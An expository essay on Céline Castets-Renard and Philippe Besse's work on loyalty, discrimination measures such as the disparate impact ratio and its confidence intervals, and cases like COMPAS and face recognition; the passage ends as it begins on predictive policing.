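# Céline Castets-Renard and Philippe Besse on bias, fairness and loyalty in algorithmic decisions

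## The authors and the French debate on loyal algorithms

Céline Castets-Renard, a professor of law, and Philippe Besse, a professor of statistics, study decisions that computer programs make or prepare about individual people, such as who gets a loan, an insurance policy, a job or early release from prison. They both study what the law can demand of such a decision when the rule behind it is derived from past data rather than written by a person. In 2018 both held posts in Toulouse, she at Université Toulouse Capitole and he at the engineering school INSA. They worked with two other statisticians, Aurélien Garivier of the École normale supérieure de Lyon and Jean-Michel Loubes of Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse.

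*L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* ("Can everyday AI be ethical?"; Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2018) is the main text by all four. The French statistical society published it in its journal in December 2018. It expands the fourth section of a contribution that Besse, Castets-Renard and Garivier made, without Loubes, to a public debate on the ethics of algorithms in 2017. Castets-Renard did not co-write the most technical paper, *Confidence Intervals for testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018), which is by Besse, Loubes and the statisticians del Barrio and Gordaliza. The joint article uses that paper's method for putting a margin of error around the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups receive favourable decisions. Loubes also published papers on repairing biased data with co-authors other than Besse and Castets-Renard.

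The names on the article are in alphabetical order and don't show who did what, but the talks that Castets-Renard and Besse each gave in spring 2017 give a better indication. In *Loyauté des traitements et décisions algorithmiques*, Castets-Renard (2017) reviewed the French and European statutes and distinguished a right to learn how a system works in general from a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The article repeats this distinction in its section on explanation. In *Loyauté des Décisions Algorithmiques*, Besse (2017) presented the measures of discrimination and the American dispute over reoffending scores that take up much of the section on bias. The split was not strict, since Besse's slides also quote the statutes. Garivier treated the work as shared. He credited both Castets-Renard and Besse with help in *Vers une intelligence artificielle responsable* (2018) and was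 still presenting the joint work, with all four names, in *Loyauté des décisions algorithmiques* (2020).

### How a rule comes out of past cases

The article deals with one family of programs, which its authors call statistical learning. A bank, for example, has files on past borrowers that include their income, occupation and address, and whether they repaid. An analyst chooses a type of model, such as a weighted sum of these characteristics or a decision tree, and a computer adjusts its parameters to make wrong predictions as rare as possible. The analyst then checks the error rate on files that were not used in the adjustment. The bank then applies the same rule to every new applicant, whose score depends on whether similar borrowers repaid in the past.

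Besse and colleagues contrast this with the statistics that grew from Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s, which served mainly to explain. Researchers tested hypotheses, such as whether a drug worked or a fertiliser raised the yield. In statistical learning, only the quality of the forecast counts, and nobody needs a theory of why it succeeds. Besse and colleagues leave aside programs that learn by trial and error, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and the sequential methods common in online shops, where they think mistakes matter less. Besse also distinguished learned rules from procedural ones, such as the system that then assigned French school-leavers to university places. Officials can publish the steps of a procedural rule, but a learned rule may consist of hundreds of decision trees, or of millions of parameters that mean nothing to a reader.

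According to Besse and colleagues, bias gets into such a rule in two ways. First, the past cases may not represent the population. Their example is genetic research, where most databases linking gene variants to disease come from people of European ancestry, so risk estimates are probably much less accurate for patients of African or Asian ancestry. Second, the cases may represent the population accurately, but the population itself may be unequal. If lenders used to turn down one group more often than its finances warranted, a rule that imitates their decisions will do the same.

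The authors add that the rule can amplify the difference, because classification algorithms are designed to separate people into groups. Suppose lenders approved 60% of applicants from one district and 40% from another, and the files contain no other useful information. The rule that reproduces these decisions with the fewest errors approves everyone from the first district and nobody from the second, since it is right six times out of ten in both. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100. Real files hold more information and the effect is seldom so stark, but replacing mixed decisions with a yes-or-no rule tends to widen the gap.

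The article's example of a self-fulfilling prediction also comes from credit. If a score overstates a borrower's risk, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which raises the repayments and therefore the chance of default. On a five-year loan of €10,000, a rate of 9% instead of 4% raises the monthly payment from about €184 to about €208, which could push a household with little to spare into default. A default then appears to confirm the score, and the next version of the rule will be trained on it. Besse and colleagues cite the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) for effects of this kind. The mechanism is plausible, but they give no figures on actual borrowers to show how large the effect is. It also harms a protected group in particular only if the initial overestimates fall more heavily on that group.

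### What "loyal" means

In French, one would say that such a rule should be *loyal*. In French law, *loyauté* means honest dealing, roughly the equivalent of good faith in English law. The term entered the debate on algorithms through a worry about search engines and marketplaces. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, proposed a duty of loyalty for online platforms. Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017) recount in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* that the court meant a platform should rank or list things in good faith and not alter the ranking to serve ends unrelated to its users' interests. The platform would therefore have to tell users its criteria, and it would not be free to choose just any criteria.

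The Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016 turned the idea of loyalty into a duty to inform. Article 49, which Castets-Renard quoted in her slides, requires platform operators to give consumers "loyal, clear and transparent" information about their terms of use and about how they list, rank and delist what they show. Article 50 requires platforms with traffic above a certain threshold to publish good practices on the same points. Besse and colleagues also read the law's loyalty as essentially an obligation to inform. The duty also applies only to platforms, which the law defines as services that rank or list other people's content, goods or services, or that bring parties together, so it does not cover a bank that scores its own loan applicants.

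The same law gave the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the task of leading a reflection on the ethics of digital technology. The CNIL chose algorithms as the theme for 2017 and invited anyone interested to hold a debate and send in the results, rather than appointing a committee of experts. Sixty partners, including insurers, unions and ministries, organised 45 events between March and October, and about 3,000 people took part. Besse spoke at a related workshop in Toulouse in June. Genotoul Societal's *Ethique des algorithmes, enjeux pour la santé* (2017) records that none of the 22 participants, most of them academics or health professionals, wanted algorithms to replace human judgement in choosing a treatment.

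In the CNIL's report of December 2017, Demiaux and Si Abdallah proposed two founding principles, loyalty and vigilance. They extended loyalty beyond platforms to all algorithms, whether or not these process personal data. In their example, a program that helps doctors decide on care should not give too much weight to keeping the hospital's beds full. They also widened the interests to be considered beyond those of the individual consumer, to include those of groups that data analysis creates and those of society as a whole, such as being exposed to a range of opinions.

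They then had difficulty with machine learning. Loyalty is a virtue of people, and the two authors say in a footnote that a "loyal algorithm" is only shorthand for loyal designers and operators. But a designer can act in good faith and still produce a program that discriminates in ways the designer cannot see. They therefore tested loyalty by effects instead of intentions. A loyal algorithm should not create, repeat or reinforce any discrimination, even without its designers' knowledge. The companion principle, vigilance, addresses the same difficulty. The effects of learned rules are hard to foresee, and responsibility is diluted along the chain from the people who collect the data to the final user, so everyone on that chain should question the system regularly and by set procedures. Peugeot (2018), in *Données massives et algorithmes*, presented both principles to the French statistical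 society on behalf of the CNIL in March 2018, on the same day that Garivier gave his talk there.

The definition in the 2018 article is narrower than the CNIL's. Besse and colleagues call a decision loyal if it does not rest on a person's membership of a protected minority, or on explicit or implicit knowledge of a sensitive personal fact. Their definition limits the information a decision can use, while the CNIL's final version concerns the decision's results. The word "implicit" matters most, because shopping habits, opinions on social networks and location data can reveal a person's sex or ethnic origin without anyone looking for it. Deleting those details from the files therefore does not make a rule neutral.

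It is unclear how much correlation counts as implicit knowledge, and the authors call this probably the hardest point to clarify. Almost everything in a bank's file is related to sex or origin to some degree, so a strict reading would exclude nearly all of it, while a loose one would exclude only obvious stand-ins. Later in the article, they describe "total" loyalty as statistical independence between the decision and the sensitive variable. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that both groups receive favourable answers at the same rate (statistical parity). This test differs from the verbal definition and is more demanding. A lender that looked only at income would arguably meet the verbal definition but fail the statistical one wherever the groups' incomes differ.

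Translation further blurs the meaning of *loyauté*. *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?*, the English version by Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, uses "fairness" throughout, whereas a bibliography entry under Castets-Renard, Besse and colleagues (2018) renders the subtitle as "Loyalty of Machine Learning Algorithms". "Fairness" fits the passages on discrimination but loses the idea of honest dealing with the user, which is all the 2016 law covers. Pégny and Ibnouhsein, writing on the transparency of algorithms, list loyalty and equity as separate norms. Besse and Castets-Renard were not consistent either. In his slides of May 2017, Besse used *loyauté* as the heading for explainability, accuracy and absence of bias together.

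### The Villani report and the three demands

A second official report, *For a Meaningful AI* (Villani, 2018), appeared between the CNIL's report and the article. It came out of a mission that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led for Prime Minister Édouard Philippe from September 2017 to March 2018. European law already required organisations, in certain cases, to assess privacy risks before processing personal data. Villani's team proposed a similar "discrimination impact assessment".

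Besse and colleagues took up this task. They agreed that the privacy assessment protects individuals but not groups, and pointed out that the Villani report did not mention the American literature on disparate impact, which goes back to the 1970s. They proposed the disparate impact ratio as a first measure for such an assessment. In the October preprint, *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?* (2018), they wrote that French law dealt only with discrimination against individuals. The journal version corrects this, quoting a 2008 law that defines indirect discrimination, and makes a narrower and better criticism, that the law recognises indirect discrimination but does not specify how to establish it in numbers. The English version still contains the original claim.

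The article sets three requirements of its own for an algorithmic decision. The decision must be free of discriminatory bias against minorities and legally protected groups. A human being must take responsibility for it, even when it has a statistical origin, and must be able to explain it intelligibly, as a doctor does to a patient. Finally, the decision must be as *juste* as possible, in the interest of the person concerned, of the community, or of both. *Juste* can mean "just" or "correct". The authors mean "correct" here, since they go on to say that such a decision comes from a better prediction, and the English version uses "accurate".

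The authors include accuracy in their list of ethical demands because a 30% error rate matters less when a streaming service recommends a film than when a judge considers whether a prisoner will reoffend. Besse had warned in 2017 against expecting more data to eliminate such errors. In his toy example, two men choose a tie each morning, one by the weather forecast and the other by tossing a coin. Facebook might learn to predict the first man's tie, but it will never predict the second man's, however much it knows about him. Besse thought that a good deal of human behaviour is like the coin toss. He put typical error rates in marketing at 15 to 30%.

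The three demands also conflict. Besse and colleagues accept that removing bias from the data reduces predictive power somewhat, at least as measured on the original sample. They also accept that the most accurate model may be one nobody can explain, and in medicine they would tolerate an opaque model only if its predictions were clearly superior. They do not rank the demands, but say that society should choose how to balance explanation and accuracy, and that the choice may differ between medicine and marketing.

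The authors deliberately left privacy and competition out of the standard. In the slides that accompany the article, *Éthique & IA au quotidien* (2018), they list five ethical questions, the first two being who owns and protects personal data, and how search engines, comparison sites and automatic pricing can hinder competition. The article sets both aside as well-identified problems. This reason is fairly convincing for privacy. The CNIL was concentrating on it, companies had an assessment method to follow, and fines could reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. There was no comparable method for discrimination by algorithm. The authors don't explain why competition is a well-identified problem. Privacy also affects the simplest check they propose for individual discrimination, which is to change a person's recorded sex or origin and see whether the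 decision changes. The check works only if someone has recorded this sensitive information, which data protection law discourages anyone from collecting.

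## Measuring discrimination: statistical theory and tests on public data

Measuring discrimination against a whole group also requires a record of who belongs to it. An auditor with that information can sort past decisions into a table of four counts. Suppose an employer receives applications from 200 women and 200 men.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 140 | 200 |
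| Men | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The disparate impact ratio divides the protected group's acceptance rate by the other group's. If an employer accepts 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means statistical parity, and the lower the ratio, the worse the protected group fares. A ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination, though the employer can still try to justify the difference on business grounds. This four-fifths threshold was first used in California in 1971, as Besse and colleagues explain in the joint article.

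The same table yields other measures. The gap between the two rates is 10 percentage points. The odds ratio, which compares the number of acceptances per refusal in each group, is 0.64. The result also depends on whether acceptances or refusals are compared. The employer refuses 60% of the men and 70% of the women, and 60 divided by 70 is 0.86, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. Besse and colleagues chose the ratio of favourable decisions because it was already widely used, and they admitted that they knew of no legal basis for preferring one measure to another.

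### The margin of error

The 0.75 could owe something to chance. If the employer had accepted four more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, therefore replace the bare comparison with a confidence interval. They first use the central limit theorem to work out how far the counts in the table, taken as shares of the sample, are likely to stray from their true values. A standard approximation, the delta method, then converts the errors in the counts into an error in the ratio. For the example, their formula reduces to

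0.75 × √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/200) ≈ 0.104

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times this amount in each direction, from about 0.55 to 0.95, so the true ratio could easily be above or below 0.8. With 20,000 women and 20,000 men and the same acceptance rates, the interval shrinks to about 0.73 to 0.77 and falls entirely below the 0.8 threshold.

The small sample shows some disadvantage for women, since its interval excludes 1. A test of whether the two rates differ can conflict with a test of whether their ratio is below 0.8. An employer with 20,000 applicants in each group might accept 38% of the women and 40% of the men. Chance would very rarely produce that gap in so large a sample, so a test of equality would find a difference, but the ratio is 0.95, well above 0.8. The joint article credits Peresie (2009) for this problem.

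The interval is an approximation that improves as the sample grows. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues later tested it in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), using Adult Income, a public extract of the 1994 United States census. They redrew the file at random 1,000 times and recalculated the ratio between women and men each time. The formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and the redrawing gave 0.349 to 0.385. The agreement is close, but the file has tens of thousands of records, so it is only weak evidence that the formula would be accurate for an employer with a few hundred applicants.

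### Who has to prove what

In a statistical test, researchers presume that a null hypothesis is true and reject it only if the data would be very unlikely under it. In the 2018 paper, Besse and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the true ratio is at or below the threshold, so the burden of proof falls on the employer.

The presumption of disparate impact is hard to refute in a small sample. Suppose again that the employer accepts 80 of 200 men, and allow the usual 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption. By the paper's formula, the employer would have to accept at least 81 of the 200 women, one more than exact parity, to refute disparate impact. If the test presumed instead that the ratio was at least 0.8, a complainant could refute that only if the employer had accepted 51 women or fewer. If the employer accepted between 52 and 80 women, whichever side had the burden of proof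 would lose.

Besse and colleagues don't argue for their choice of presumption, and they don't keep to it. Their second public dataset, German Credit, contains records of a bank's customers, and many researchers say it shows discrimination by origin. They found a ratio of 0.77, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87, and concluded that nobody could show discrimination from these data, because 0.77 was not significantly below 0.8. That conclusion puts the burden of proof on the complainant. Under the test they set out a few pages earlier, the bank would have to refute disparate impact, and it could not do so with a ratio of 0.77. The data are inconclusive, so the verdict depends entirely on the presumption.

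### Adult Income

Most of the experiments use the census file. It lists each person's age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours and other details, and the task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. A prediction of high income stands in for granting a loan. The 2018 paper compares actual incomes with the predictions of two models. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability, while a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the disparate impact ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets.

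| | By sex | By origin |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incomes | 0.36 (0.34–0.39) | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 (0.21–0.30) | 0.51 (0.41–0.60) |
| Random forest | 0.32 (0.27–0.37) | 0.58 (0.52–0.61) |
| Logistic regression without sex and origin | 0.27 (0.23–0.31) | 0.56 (0.46–0.66) |
| Random forest without sex and origin | 0.32 (0.28–0.38) | 0.58 (0.48–0.68) |

Besse and colleagues say that both models reinforce the bias in the data. On the intervals alone, this is clear only for logistic regression by sex, where the top of the model's interval (0.30) is below the bottom of the interval for actual incomes (0.34). The other intervals overlap, which doesn't prove that the ratios are equal. A sharper test would compare the actual and predicted incomes of the same people, but Besse and colleagues report no such comparison.

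Later work supports the doubt about the random forest. In *European Compliance of AI Systems*, Besse (2022) returned to the census file with a larger sample, in which 11.6% of the women and 31.5% of the men had high incomes. Logistic regression again gave a ratio of 0.25, significantly below the ratio in the data. The random forest gave 0.36, and Besse now wrote that it reproduced the bias faithfully without adding to it. It was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression, at 86% against 84%. The joint article's claim that a learned rule "will" amplify an existing difference is therefore too strong, because only some models do so on some data.

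In the 2020 survey, Besse and colleagues also tested whether the models served women badly merely because they had fewer examples of women to learn from. The file contains about twice as many men as women, so the team cut the number of men from 32,650 to 16,192 to match the women and trained the models again. The ratios hardly changed, so the number of women in the file was not the main cause. The remaining suspected cause is the relationship between sex and income in the records.

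### Removing the sensitive variable

The lower two rows of the table show the results of deleting sex and origin from the data before training. For sex, the logistic regression ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.27, well within the margin of error, and the random forest ratio stayed at 0.32. The 2020 survey found the same with other models, and accuracy also barely changed.

The reason is that other columns carry much of the same information. In Besse's analysis of the census file, women worked fewer hours on average and held less senior jobs, although their level of education was about the same as men's. They were also more likely to have children without living in a couple. The original file even has a column with the values "husband" and "wife". The 2020 survey excludes this column from its models as redundant, so its result doesn't depend on such an obvious indicator of sex.

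In an independent survey, *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, Charpentier (2022) argues that stand-ins of this kind become easier to find as companies add more data. In one of his examples, from 2015, Noah Deneau searched anonymised New York taxi records, which did not include religion, for drivers who were regularly inactive at Muslim prayer times. He quickly found four who might fit the pattern. The example shows that a stand-in can exist, though nobody confirmed that the four drivers were devout Muslims.

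In 2018, Besse and colleagues concluded from the census results that "social determinism" was stronger than the sensitive variables, and that a woman could expect to earn less whatever her education. The first claim describes the table fairly. The table does not support the second, because its ratios compare all women with all men without controlling for education or anything else.

### The swap test

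Besse and colleagues adapted the joint article's check for individual discrimination from Themis, a program by Galhotra and colleagues that automatically tests software for discrimination. An analyst switches each person's recorded sex in a set of test cases, runs the model again and counts the people whose decision changes. This is a computerised form of situation testing, in which testers send an employer matched applications. The authors regard anyone whose decision changes as a victim of discrimination, even if the number of such people is too small to be statistically significant.

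This test catches a model that uses sex directly. But if the model has no column for sex, changing the recorded sex cannot change the decision, so the count is always zero. The logistic regression without sex or origin would therefore pass, although it gives women favourable predictions at 27% of the rate for men. The 2020 survey calls such testing irrelevant to the fairness of learned rules.

Besse reported in 2022 that a swap test on the census file gave a ratio of 0.90 and so detected no discrimination, while the ratio between real women and men was 0.25. A ratio below 1 suggests that the recorded sex still changed some decisions. The joint article's stricter standard counts every changed decision, so the test would have detected some discrimination under it. Under either standard, the test misses nearly all of the difference between women and men.

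A company could also cheat on a test that checks whether changing a person's recorded sex changes the decision. In the survey, Besse and colleagues built a version of each model that scored every person twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and kept the better result. This version always passes the test because swapping the recorded sex can't change the outcome. It had little effect on the disparate impact ratio, so they prefer to measure decisions about real people.

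The survey suggests that a more realistic test would change the characteristics that depend on sex as well as sex itself. It cites a method by Black, Yeom and Fredrikson that matches each woman with a comparable man using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. A woman who works longer hours than most women might then be matched with a man who works longer hours than most men. The test then includes characteristics that can stand in for sex, but it also discounts every average difference between women and men, including differences that a lender might have good reason to consider.

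### Treating the groups differently

In the same survey, the authors tried two ways of correcting the predictions for women. They first trained one model on the women and another on the men. The ratio rose for all three types of model, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. But the ratio in the predictions moved only slightly closer to the ratio in the data, which is about 0.36 and also far below 0.8.

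They then tried what they call positive discrimination. A single model scores everyone, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as a prediction of high income. They kept this cut-off for men and lowered it for women until the ratio in the training data was close to 0.8. The ratio on new data also reached about 0.8, and they describe the overall loss of accuracy as reasonable.

That average does not show a large rise in errors about women. The authors write that more than half of "the predictions that should have been false" for women came out true. Taken literally, this means the model labelled most low-income women as high earners, which can't be right. If the model predicts high incomes for 31.5% of men, the share who actually had them, a ratio of 0.8 means it does so for about 25% of women. Only 11.6% of women had high incomes, so more than half of those predictions for women would have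 to be wrong. The authors probably meant this. A better model could do little to reduce these errors, because they follow from the gap in actual incomes.

Whether such errors matter depends on who bears the consequences. Goglin, writing in The Conversation in 2021, argued against correcting for the income gap in credit scores because it would lead women into excessive debt. Besse found this somewhat paternalistic. In his simplified decision tree, 8.1% of low-income men wrongly received a favourable prediction, against 1.6% of low-income women. A bank using it would already be taking more chances on men. He therefore trained separate models and lowered the cut-off for women to 0.3 for a random forest and 0.2 for a decision tree, aiming to make these mistakes equally common in both groups. This seems a better argument for correction than the 0.8 target, since the bank would only be extending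 to women a tolerance it already shows to men. Besse accepts that the bank's risk would rise. Neither he nor Goglin can say how much debt would go unpaid, because the census file contains no loans.

### Repairing the data

A statistician can change the data before training instead of correcting the decisions. In the joint article, Besse and colleagues describe a repair method from Feldman and colleagues (2015), which Loubes studied further with del Barrio and others. It alters the recorded characteristics so that their distributions in the two groups become as similar as possible. Suppose the typical woman in a file works 36 hours a week and the typical man 44. The repaired file might record 40 for both. Likewise, the woman with the tenth-longest hours out of every hundred women would get the same value as the man with the tenth-longest hours out of every hundred men. People keep their rank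 within their own group, but their hours no longer reveal which group they belong to.

Applying this to one column at a time could leave differences in how the columns combine, which a model could still use. Women and men might have the same distributions of hours and of ages, for example, while the combination of long hours and young age remained much more common among men. A full repair has to match the characteristics jointly, which becomes harder with every added column.

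If the repair succeeds, any model that uses only the repaired data will treat the groups alike, so an auditor wouldn't have to check each model separately. The alternative, which has to be repeated for each model, is to leave the data unchanged and train the model with a penalty for any association between its predictions and the sensitive variable.

Both approaches reduce accuracy. The census file allows a rough calculation of the minimum loss. Women make up about a third of the file, and the way to reach statistical parity that requires the fewest errors is to raise their rate of favourable predictions from 11.6% to the men's 31.5%. Even a program with access to everyone's true income would then have to misclassify about 6.6% of the people in the file, or about 4.5% to reach a ratio of 0.8. A real model would also make its ordinary errors, though some of them might happen to bring the two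 rates closer together.

How much this loss matters depends on what the training sample records. If it records past decisions by prejudiced managers, a rule that copies them less closely may be better. The loss matters more when the target is a fact, such as a person's income or whether a borrower repaid.

The ideal behind data repair is total loyalty, meaning that the decision is statistically independent of the sensitive variable. This is much stricter than the four-fifths threshold. A bank that approves 50% of men can meet the threshold by approving 40% of women, but total loyalty requires 50%. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in both groups, not just the approval rate at one cut-off. No finite sample can confirm that a ratio is exactly 1, since the confidence interval will always include other values. Besse wrote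 in 2022 that independence was a theoretical definition and of no practical use for detecting or measuring bias, which is why he went back to ratios.

Statistical parity is also easy to achieve badly. The 2018 paper on confidence intervals points out that changing the outcomes of an arbitrary set of people in the protected group is enough. A bank could achieve parity by approving women by lottery until their approval rate matched men's, but the women most able to repay might still go without a loan.

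### What public data leave out

The ratio of 0.36 describes the incomes of American women and men in the 1994 census file, not decisions by a lender or employer. It shows how large a disparity a model can inherit from society, but Besse and colleagues say that forecasting income involves no discrimination in itself. A real lender would know about past debts and the size of the loan, and would choose a cut-off based on what a default costs, whereas most of the experiments used 0.5. Any of these differences could raise or lower the ratio.

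The file may also not represent the American population accurately. It came with a column of sampling weights, which normally indicate how many people each respondent represents, but the authors deleted it because its meaning was not very clear to them. Besse suspected that the survey had over-represented heads of household, since so many of the women in it were raising children alone. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it would not correct for this kind of bias.

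A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so it can't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Its applicants may also differ from everyone else, for instance because people who expect a refusal don't apply. The census file has neither problem, because it records an income for everybody. This makes it convenient for comparing methods but poor preparation for auditing a bank. Besse called it a "toy" example in 2022, and hoped that the test environments planned in the draft European AI Act would give researchers something more representative.

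## Evidence from systems in use: COMPAS, face recognition and predictive policing

The joint article draws its evidence from systems in use mainly from one American case, COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, largely from a detailed questionnaire. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its journalists matched the scores with later court and jail records and published the data. Most of the people scored were defendants awaiting trial, although Besse and colleagues describe them as released prisoners and the decision at stake as parole.

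COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and checked whether defendants were arrested again within two years. It published the following counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
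| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the defendants who were not arrested again. COMPAS had put 805 of the 1,795 black defendants in this group in the higher-risk category, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants. The score therefore failed the test of equal error rates for both false positives and false negatives.

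Northpointe replied that a rating meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of those who were black and 59% of those who were white were arrested again, a share known as the rating's predictive value. A judge who has to guess the outcome from a rating will care most about predictive value, while a defendant who would not have reoffended will care most about the false positive rate.

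Northpointe also argued that the score was about equally accurate for both groups. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Besse and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.7 for COMPAS, which they call rather weak, and an error rate of 30 to 40%. ProPublica's counts give similar error rates, 36% for black defendants and 33% for white defendants.

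### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Take a group in which a share *p* reoffends (the base rate). If the score misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, it correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. If its predictive value is PPV, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

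FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the predictive value is 0.6 and the false negative rate 0.35 in both groups, but half of one group reoffends and 40% of the other. The false positive rates are then

1 × 0.667 × 0.65 ≈ 43%

0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65 ≈ 29%

The difference in false positive rates follows from the groups' different base rates; nobody designed it into this score. The only ways to remove it are to give up equal predictive value, give up equal false negative rates, or eliminate false positives entirely.

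Besse and colleagues go further and write that the errors can only be unbalanced against African Americans. The formula doesn't imply that. In the example, a score could have a false positive rate of 29% in both groups and keep a predictive value of 0.6 if it missed 57% of the reoffenders in the first group and 35% in the second, though few courts would want such a score.

### A mistake about Northpointe's defence

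The joint article also gets Northpointe's defence wrong. According to Besse and colleagues, Northpointe showed that scores had similar distributions in both groups, so that selection rates were alike and the disparate impact ratio was not significant. ProPublica's counts contradict this. COMPAS rated 1,522 of 3,696 black defendants (41%) as low risk, compared with 1,600 of 2,454 white defendants (65%). If a low-risk rating is treated as the favourable decision, the disparate impact ratio is 0.63. Besse's own method gives a confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.66, entirely below the four-fifths threshold.

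Chouldechova's result assumes equal predictive value and does not involve equal selection rates. In the worked example, the score flags 54% of the first group and 43% of the second, so the selection rates differ.

The article's version of Northpointe's defence would even reverse ProPublica's result. Suppose COMPAS had flagged half of each group and misclassified 35% of each group, with base rates of 50% and 40% as before. The false positive rate would be 35% in the group that reoffends more and 37.5% in the other. If Northpointe had shown what the article says it showed, ProPublica should have found a slightly *higher* false positive rate among white defendants. The impasse the article describes is real, but its explanation works only if it uses predictive value instead of selection rates.

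### Accuracy before fairness

Besse and colleagues think people should have asked first whether the predictions were accurate. An error rate of 30 to 40%, they write, largely discredits the product, whatever its effect on each group. The formula gives them some support, because better prediction would greatly reduce the conflict, though not end it. With a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 7%, a gap of three percentage points instead of 14.

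They also cite an experiment by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), who recruited people online with no particular legal expertise and showed them short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's file. When the researchers pooled the participants' predictions by majority vote, 67% were correct, against 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. A linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was also about 67% accurate.

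These participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges don't. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem repeated the experiment in 2020 and got a similar result under the same conditions, but statistical models did better than people when the participants received no such feedback. This objection doesn't affect the finding that a two-variable model matches COMPAS. That finding undermines the case for buying a secret formula, though it doesn't show that judges would do better without any score. A 35% error rate is a serious fault only if something better is available, and the article doesn't compare it with judges' own decisions.

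In Dressel and Farid's experiment, participants who were not told a defendant's race still had a false positive rate of 37% for black defendants and 27% for white ones. A gap in this direction can therefore arise without COMPAS, even when the people making the predictions don't know the defendant's race. COMPAS does not ask for race either, although some of its questions may act as proxies for it.

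The base rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, are rates of new arrests. If the police were more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference would come from policing. The apparent equality in predictive value would then also be doubtful, because more of the white defendants counted as false positives would have reoffended without being caught. ProPublica's counts show that outcomes were unequal, but they can't separate these causes or settle whether the inequality was unlawful, which depends on whether using the score was justified.

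### Groups missing from the data

For face recognition, Besse and colleagues give error rates of about 30% for women of African descent and 1% for men of European descent. They think the likely reason is that the training photographs included too few of these women. The figures closely match those in Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Identifying the person is a different task, so the figures don't measure mistaken identification.

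In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory that measured identification directly, using the software with which police searched their national database of photographs. At one of the lower settings for accepting a match, searches for people who were not in the test database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, with a rate of 9.9% for black women. These error rates were much lower than 30%, but the gap between groups was still very large. The figures apply to one program at one setting, which operators can change, and not to face recognition in general.

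French police also run searches of this kind. According to *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025), a report by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the main police database holds around 10 million face photographs, and the system is used more than 1,600 times a day on average.

The article's other example of under-representation, genetic databases, has held up better. Its source, Popejoy and Fullerton (2016), found that 81% of participants in studies linking gene variants to disease had European ancestry. Castets-Renard and Besse expected predictions to be less accurate for other patients, and Alicia Martin and colleagues confirmed this in 2019. Genetic scores predicted traits about 4.5 times less accurately for people of African ancestry than for people of European ancestry. The article's claim that patients of African or Asian ancestry had nothing to expect from genomic medicine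 was too strong, because the scores were still about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for people of European ancestry.

### Predictive policing

In March 2019, Castets-Renard, Besse, Loubes and the computer scientist Laurent Perrussel completed *Encadrement des risques techniques et juridiques des activités de police prédictive*, a study of predictive policing for a research centre of the French Interior Ministry. Gindre and Chambon, in *L'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice*, quote its definition of predictive policing, which covers calculating both the probability of a future crime and the probability that a person already under suspicion will act.

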